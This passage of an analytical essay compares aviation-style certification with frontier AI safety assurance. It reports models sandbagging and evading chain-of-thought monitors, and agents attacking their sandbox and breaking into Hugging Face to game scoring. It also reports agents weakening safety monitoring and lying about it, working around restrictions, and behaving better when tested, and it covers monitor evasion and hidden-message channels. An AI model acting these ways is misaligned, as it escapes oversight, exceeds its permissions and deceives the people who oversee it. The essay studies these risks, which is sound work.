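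OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding computer system when given an extremely hard task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. The announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often Astra might still do this. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

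The last step of the argument became weaker. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to hide, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that the model did this under instruction. But a monitor matters most when the alignment tests have missed something, and then the developer can't assume that the model will reveal its reasoning in its chain of thought.

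### Safety cases for frontier AI

The system cards contain most of the parts of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries followed. AI researchers began adapting them to AI in earnest in 2024.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed that developers first state which outcomes are unacceptable, then argue that the model won't cause them during a particular period of deployment. Their threshold for an unacceptable outcome was billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The argument can take four forms: the model is too weak to cause such an outcome, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it. Anthropic used the weakness argument for new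 biological weapons, the controls argument for known ones, and something like the trustworthiness argument for sabotage. Marie Buhl and colleagues, also writing in 2024, considered a broader range of hazards and briefly discussed safety work before and after release.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the most detailed criticism from safety engineering. They think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but kept too little of the method. In their view, researchers often argue that a model is safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe instead because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm.

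Under the traditional method, engineers first ask whether they can remove the hazard. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, that could mean taking the relevant material out of the training data, but Feakins and colleagues think the amount of data makes complete removal impossible. The engineers would then train the model to refuse, which reduces the risk, and add further protections because that training is imperfect. Some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more protection. The engineers record each step in a hazard log, which they keep revising until they retire the system.

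Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by Hilton and others that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for weak systems. They think such arguments may matter more for strong systems, because a powerful and opaque model makes it more important that the people around it work safely.

Their criticism fits the early research papers better than the laboratories' recent practice. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before its own staff could use it widely, and OpenAI changed both its training data and its grading to improve Astra's alignment. However, the laboratories mostly report these measures alongside the test results. They rarely trace a hazard from its source through each control to the risk that remains, so an outsider can't easily see which control matters most or what would happen if it failed.

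Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which hazards to include in a hazard analysis of frontier models, and that specific requirements are very hard to derive without established standards. Engineers usually multiply the probability of harm by its severity, but if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to outweigh everything else. Feakins and colleagues respond with the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a developer stop when the cost of further protection would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. That rule doesn't resolve the problem by itself, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to a possible loss that has no limit.

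Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that writing one harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The worry is that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to say it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers already use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve an earlier decision.

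Greenblatt's worry has a precedent. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe because of its long record. A better format might not have helped them. An AI laboratory has an even stronger reason to reach a favourable conclusion, since it may lose customers and its lead if it delays a release. Independent reviewers with access to the evidence could reduce this bias, but neither company's framework requires them for every release.

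### What went wrong in 2026

Several of the year's worst incidents happened during internal testing, where an argument that covered only public release would not have applied. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

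OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had adequate protection but did not apply it where the agents were running. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks, strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and did not restart a large training run until 28 August. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

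Outsiders often heard about incidents late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age (2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that it had no satisfying explanation.

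Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The company took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called unacceptable.

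None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophe is very low. They are stronger evidence against relying on monitoring to catch what the tests miss. A monitor can only contain a dangerous action if it works faster than the damage spreads, and a mistake is much easier to notice on a police website than in a company's own research code. Nobody can calculate from the disclosures how often such incidents happen, because the companies decide what to look for and don't publish a complete count of the tasks their agents carried out.

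### Legal duties

Lawmakers have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties, mostly by requiring developers to publish and report:

| Law or code | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
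| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, document them for the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents | Voluntary since 2025, as a way to comply with the AI Act |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and deadlines for the American laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first of their kind in any state. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for a company of that size, so publicity may deter it more than the fine.

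SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A definition based on computing power can therefore exclude some of the most capable models as training becomes more efficient.

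### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. To go beyond a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick.

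Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve. It also stays informative, whereas many tests of dangerous capabilities have become too easy. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the company had to rely more on staff impressions.

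A model's perplexity depends on how it divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, and another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, both give the passage the same probability, since 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰. The laboratories could make their figures comparable by measuring per character on an agreed set of texts, which they would have to keep out of everyone's training data.

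Kaplan raised more basic objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while also publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its text prediction. A laboratory at the limit could keep increasing the abilities that the limit was supposed to control. Reinforcement learning can also teach models to game their tests, as the agents at Hugging Face apparently tried to do.

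## The two sets of acceptance criteria compared, and what transfers to alignment

Control software faces its strictest criteria in aircraft, so certified flight control makes the clearest contrast with the release of a frontier model.

| Criterion | Certified flight control | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Detailed requirements, each linked to code and tests | General rules of behaviour and a list of prohibited uses |
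| Operating domain | A stated flight envelope on a particular type of aircraft | Almost any request, and many tasks that involve other software |
| Hazard analysis | Covers every function and classes each failure by its effect | Covers a few catastrophic risks, mostly through capability thresholds |
| Type of evidence | Development records, analysis, ground and flight tests | Mostly tests of the trained model, then monitoring |
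| Tolerated failure rate | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure | No agreed number, only verdicts such as "very low" |
| Independence of the assessor | A public authority, which delegates some work to the manufacturer's staff | The developer, with evidence from outside testers |
| Change control | The manufacturer reassesses a change before it enters service | The developer compares a new model with an earlier one and can revise its own thresholds |
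| Fallback | A verified backup or a pilot | Refusal, a weaker model, or withdrawal from sale |
| Burden of proof | The manufacturer has to show compliance before the aircraft enters service | The developer decides what it has to show |

Safety engineers and AI researchers have already drawn much of this comparison. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts the two fields on specifications, operating domains, hazards, failure rates and the choice of assessor. Feakins and colleagues contrast them on the type of evidence, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) does so on the burden of proof. The rows on change control and fallback are new.

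### Where the differences matter most

The operating domain matters most because the other criteria depend on it. Engineers can't list a system's hazards or choose representative tests until they know how people will use it. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, point to type certification, in which the FAA approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. They argue that a model's scores on puzzles and generic tasks are likewise poor evidence that it can safely help select military targets.

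Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a broader argument, based largely on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, so a reliable component can still be part of an unsafe system. The X-15 crash fits this description well. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. That goes too far, because a developer can still assess a general model separately for each kind of use, although a single assessment can't cover them all.

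Aviation also has a numerical target for risk. Khlaaf and Myers West trace such targets to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on nuclear power. Starr suggested that the risk from nuclear power should be no higher than the risks people routinely accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. In his scheme, engineers calculate the risk, and democratic institutions decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI laboratories now do both. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that DO-178C sets out how much assurance aircraft software needs at each level of risk, whereas developers of frontier models have to decide this for themselves.

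The objection is sound because most of the people at risk had no part in the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss the danger from autonomous models as speculative, since OpenAI's agents have now broken into another company's systems.

Certified control also falls short of its own ideal. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the approval work on the 737 MAX, and key FAA officials didn't know that Boeing had made the flight-control function much more powerful during development. The limit of 10⁻⁹ is a design target that no test can confirm. Most industrial controllers never go through certification, and refineries used model predictive control long before anyone had proved it stable. An AI laboratory could match ordinary industrial practice and still fall far short of aviation's standards.

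### What 10,000 clean test runs show

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no dangerous action. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If customers then run the model a million times a day, the tests don't rule out 300 dangerous actions a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 3 million test runs with no dangerous action, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion.

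The same failure rate can be excellent for a system that is rarely used. A protection system that fails in 0.03 per cent of demands reaches the second-highest safety integrity level on the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. If a plant needs that system once a year, it will fail about once in 3,300 years. The AI model is more dangerous at the same rate because people use it far more often.

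The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the tests left out long jobs with access to a company's servers, and these make up 1 per cent of use. That is 10,000 runs a day, and the tests set no limit on how many of them fail. Or suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests as tests and behaves well in them, regardless of how it would behave in real use. Then only the other 1,000 test runs are evidence about real use, and the limit rises from 300 failures a day to 3,000.

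Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That conclusion is a little generous, since a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would pass the same test 37 per cent of the time. They add that the result may not hold in future, because other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to sharing the road with them.

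One advantage AI developers have over aircraft manufacturers is that they collect evidence very quickly after release. A million runs in one day with no observed failures would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 3 per million. But this works only for failures that monitoring detects and that people can tolerate happening once.

Developers could also make the assumptions behind their tests easier to see. In their survey of learning-based control, Schoellig and colleagues list the prior knowledge each method requires next to the guarantees it provides. They note that one method's uncertainty estimates become overconfident if the engineer chooses the wrong basis functions. A system card could similarly state, next to each test result, which uses the test represents and what would make the result misleading.

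### Tests that vary too little

An adaptive controller needs persistent excitation, signals that vary enough to separate its unknown parameters. Tests of AI models can fail in a similar way. The analogy is new, and a toy model shows how it works. Let the chance that a model refuses a harmful request be

refusal = A + B·t

where t is 1 if the request looks like a test and 0 if it doesn't. If every harmful request in the test set looks like a test, the results determine only the sum A + B. A model with A = 1 and B = 0 always refuses. A model with A = 0 and B = 1 refuses only when it recognises a test. Both get a perfect score, and ten times as many tests of the same kind would not separate them.

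To separate them, the developer needs harmful requests that don't look like tests, perhaps copied from real use. When Anthropic tried to suppress Mythos 5's recognition of tests, it was in effect trying to change t inside the model.

The analogy's weak point is that nobody has a complete list of a language model's unknowns. Control engineers know how many parameters they are estimating and can calculate whether the signals vary enough to estimate them. An AI developer may vary the topic, language and length of the tasks and still miss the feature that the model responds to. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case, a deliberately planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without its trigger. The analogy can therefore help a developer find gaps in a set of tests, but it can't show that no gaps remain.

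### The same model in a different deployment

A model of a plant may be accurate enough for a gentle controller but useless for an aggressive one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews learned models that AI systems use to predict the consequences of their actions, and reaches a similar conclusion. Accurate predictions are not enough to make such a model safe, because errors elsewhere, for example in memory or planning, can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

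*Science of Safe AI* (2025) comes close to directly comparing control with AI safety. It reports on a workshop of researchers in control theory, formal methods, machine learning and language models, including Naira Hovakimyan, one of the inventors of L1 adaptive control. The participants agreed that safety depends on context, because the same action can cause a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another. Scale matters too, since a software fault across a fleet of cars does more harm than one bad driver.

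A simple calculation, also new, shows how feedback can make an AI system's total error depend on how it is deployed. Suppose each step of a task multiplies the system's accumulated error by g and adds one unit of new error. If a person checks each step and removes half the accumulated error, g is 0.5 and the total stays below 2. If the system works alone and builds on its own mistakes, g might be 1.05, and the total after 100 steps is about 2,600. A test of single answers would give the same score in both cases.

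The attack on Hugging Face may be a real example, since OpenAI's agents were running without the safeguards it used for customers.

A general-purpose model has too many deployments for anyone to assess each one. A developer could group them by how many steps the system takes without review, which tools it can use and whether anyone can undo its actions. UL 4600, a self-driving industry standard that the safety engineer Philip Koopman helped to write, already ties the safety argument to a stated operating domain.

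But users can easily move a language model from one group to another. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that a trivial loop can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out.

### Small steps and impossible goals

Anderson advised engineers to change an adaptive controller in small steps and to have it report when the plant can't meet the goal. The comparison with AI is new, but laboratories already follow part of this advice. A developer might give a model to 1,000 users before a million, or let an agent read files before letting it change them. Each step tests the model in conditions close to those the developer has already assessed, and if something goes wrong, the latest change is the likely cause.

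The advice about impossible goals may be even more useful. AI agents sometimes take extreme actions when they can't reach their goal, as the X-15's controller did in thin air. In OpenAI's tests without the normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the surrounding computer system when given an extremely hard task. Developers could train models on some tasks that are impossible within the rules and reward them for reporting that the tasks are impossible.

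A model trained this way might also give up on tasks that are difficult but possible. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks are impossible and the model reports all of them, but wrongly reports 5 per cent of the rest. About five out of six reports would then be false, and users would soon ignore them.

Small steps are also harder to define in training than in deployment. An engineer can measure a rise in gain from 1 to 10, but there is no agreed measure of how much two AI models differ, as the dispute over perplexity shows. A small change in the training data may greatly change a model's behaviour.

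Even small increases in risk can add up. If a developer accepts each new model because it is at most 5 per cent riskier than the last, the risk after 20 releases could be about 2.7 times the original. Developers should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline.

### Proofs about the surrounding system

Run-time assurance requires proof only for a simple monitor and backup, which surround a controller that nobody has fully verified. Researchers have proposed the same approach for AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that guarantees could cover only some modules of a system, which would leave less for people to control. It also suggests turning part of what a model has learned into verified code. This won't work for everything a model learns, just as a physicist can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method they have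 discovered, but not for how they recognise their own mother.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the link to control explicit and proposes a version of the Simplex architecture. The monitor checks, at least two steps ahead, whether the backup controller could still recover the system. If the backup controller couldn't, it takes over at the next step. With this design, nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe over a long period.

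The system around an AI agent is mostly software, such as the isolation that keeps the agent off the internet and the permissions that control which files it can change. Engineers can write exact requirements for these. A proof that an agent can't open a network connection holds however capable the agent is and whether or not it recognises that it is being tested, provided the proof covers every route out. AI agents also often have an easier fallback than aircraft, because they can stop.

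The approach is much weaker when the harm passes through a permitted channel. A vehicle's monitor can measure the distance to an obstacle, but nobody can measure how close a conversation is to helping someone build a weapon. *Science of Safe AI* also notes that the lack of ground truth during operation limits run-time monitors.

Ammann suggests restricting the channel. If a verifier accepts only a solution that is provably correct and unique, a hostile AI can either give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. With 1,024 acceptable solutions, its choice among them could carry ten bits of a hidden message. The restriction would work for some mathematical problems, but much useful work, such as writing a report, has countless acceptable results.

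### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to cover the AI system's effects on the world as well as the software around it. Their group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, and anyone can check the result.

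In the vehicle with the braking monitor, for example, the world model is the equation for the braking distance, the specification is that the vehicle never hits the obstacle, and the verifier checks each command against both. The world model doesn't have to be exact. If the road may be wet, the model can allow for any braking rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s², and a proof that covers the whole range holds on both wet and dry roads. Ammann calls such a model a sound over-approximation.

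The main argument for the approach is that testing can't provide enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is hard to rule out by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues think that, above some level of risk, the developer should have to demonstrate safety, as aircraft manufacturers do.

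They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a technology before relying on it, but weaker support for formal proof, because bridge designers also rely on generous safety margins and experience.

Writing a world model by hand is slow. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn their own world models while building a symbolic version that software can verify. It cites research in which agents learned world models with measurable error. But the work on Gaussian processes shows that bounding a learned model's error can be hard, because any bound also needs an assumption that the data can't supply.

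### What ARIA's programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Ammann later took over as director. ARIA originally planned to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams were to develop methods for providing such guarantees.

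The programme changed course in late 2025. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work, but general models were improving so fast that it expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It moved £18 million from that plan to software tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could finish.

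The reasons for the change matter for any attempt to copy certification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had counted on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which events disproved. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use an equally powerful model without one. Aviation's rules work partly because an authority can ground an uncertified aircraft.

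One commenter on Ammann's reply to the critics called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. ARIA has not yet reported a physical system that operates under one of the programme's guarantees. The application it features most prominently concerns drug supply chains. The team working on it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the industry's processes and is now working with companies to test the team's tools. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, have done theoretical work closer to control, publishing a paper in April 2026 on how to combine Lyapunov functions.

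ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Formal proof has already worked in cybersecurity. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Cybersecurity also avoids much of the difficulty with world models, because a program is a formal object that engineers can describe exactly. Whether similar guarantees can cover physical systems is a harder question that remains open. Ammann still hopes to achieve them there with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, using learned Lyapunov functions as one possible form of proof. ARIA's programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

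### The case against guarantees

Critics' most basic objection is that nobody has a plant model of the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and only approximately to physical machines. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing. Engineers used formal verification to show that the rover's software would not fail because of internal bugs, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

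The problem is much worse in biology, where some advocates hope to prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a cautious model could leave out most of this detail. To show that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the wider plan is beyond present capabilities.

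Hatfield-Dodds argues that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The history of control supports this. The stability proofs for neural controllers were correct, but engineers still had to find a bound on the model's error, and often couldn't. Hatfield-Dodds also says that even small language models have far too many weights to verify. That matters less here, because Ammann wants guarantees about a system's outputs, not the weights of the large model that produces them.

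A complete safety specification may be even harder to write than a world model. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. That limit is sensible, but it excludes much of what people use frontier models for.

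*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that an AI system can't be safe, trusted and general at once, if a safe system never makes a false claim and a general one matches or exceeds people at every task. A simplified version of the argument uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will ever stop. If the AI answers "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Either "yes" or "no" would be false, so a safe AI has to decline to answer. The program then stops, and a person who trusts the AI can work this out and answer correctly, so the AI isn't general. The theorem rules out a system that meets all of these strict definitions, but it doesn't prevent a guarantee for a power grid, where an AI can decline to answer such puzzles without doing its job any worse.

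An AI model may also recognise when people are testing it, which an aircraft can't do. Supporters of proofs rightly see this as a reason to prefer them for a gatekeeper or an isolated computer, since a proof covers every input whether or not anyone is watching. But a world model sometimes has to include the AI's own behaviour. If engineers base that part on observation and the AI behaves better when observed, the world model will be too optimistic.

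Delay is also a risk, because many people will use an unverified system if the verified one arrives late or does less. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written and verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Aviation's committee on machine learning has been working since 2019 and has only a draft standard, whereas Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 after three months. If certifying a model took years, most users would have moved to a newer one by the time it was certified.

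Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it wouldn't help with modelling and specification until superintelligence, if ever. The rapid progress that made ARIA change its plans supports the first prediction. Ammann expects people to put more of their effort into checking specifications and assumptions, because a proof can be valid even when the specification or an assumption is wrong.
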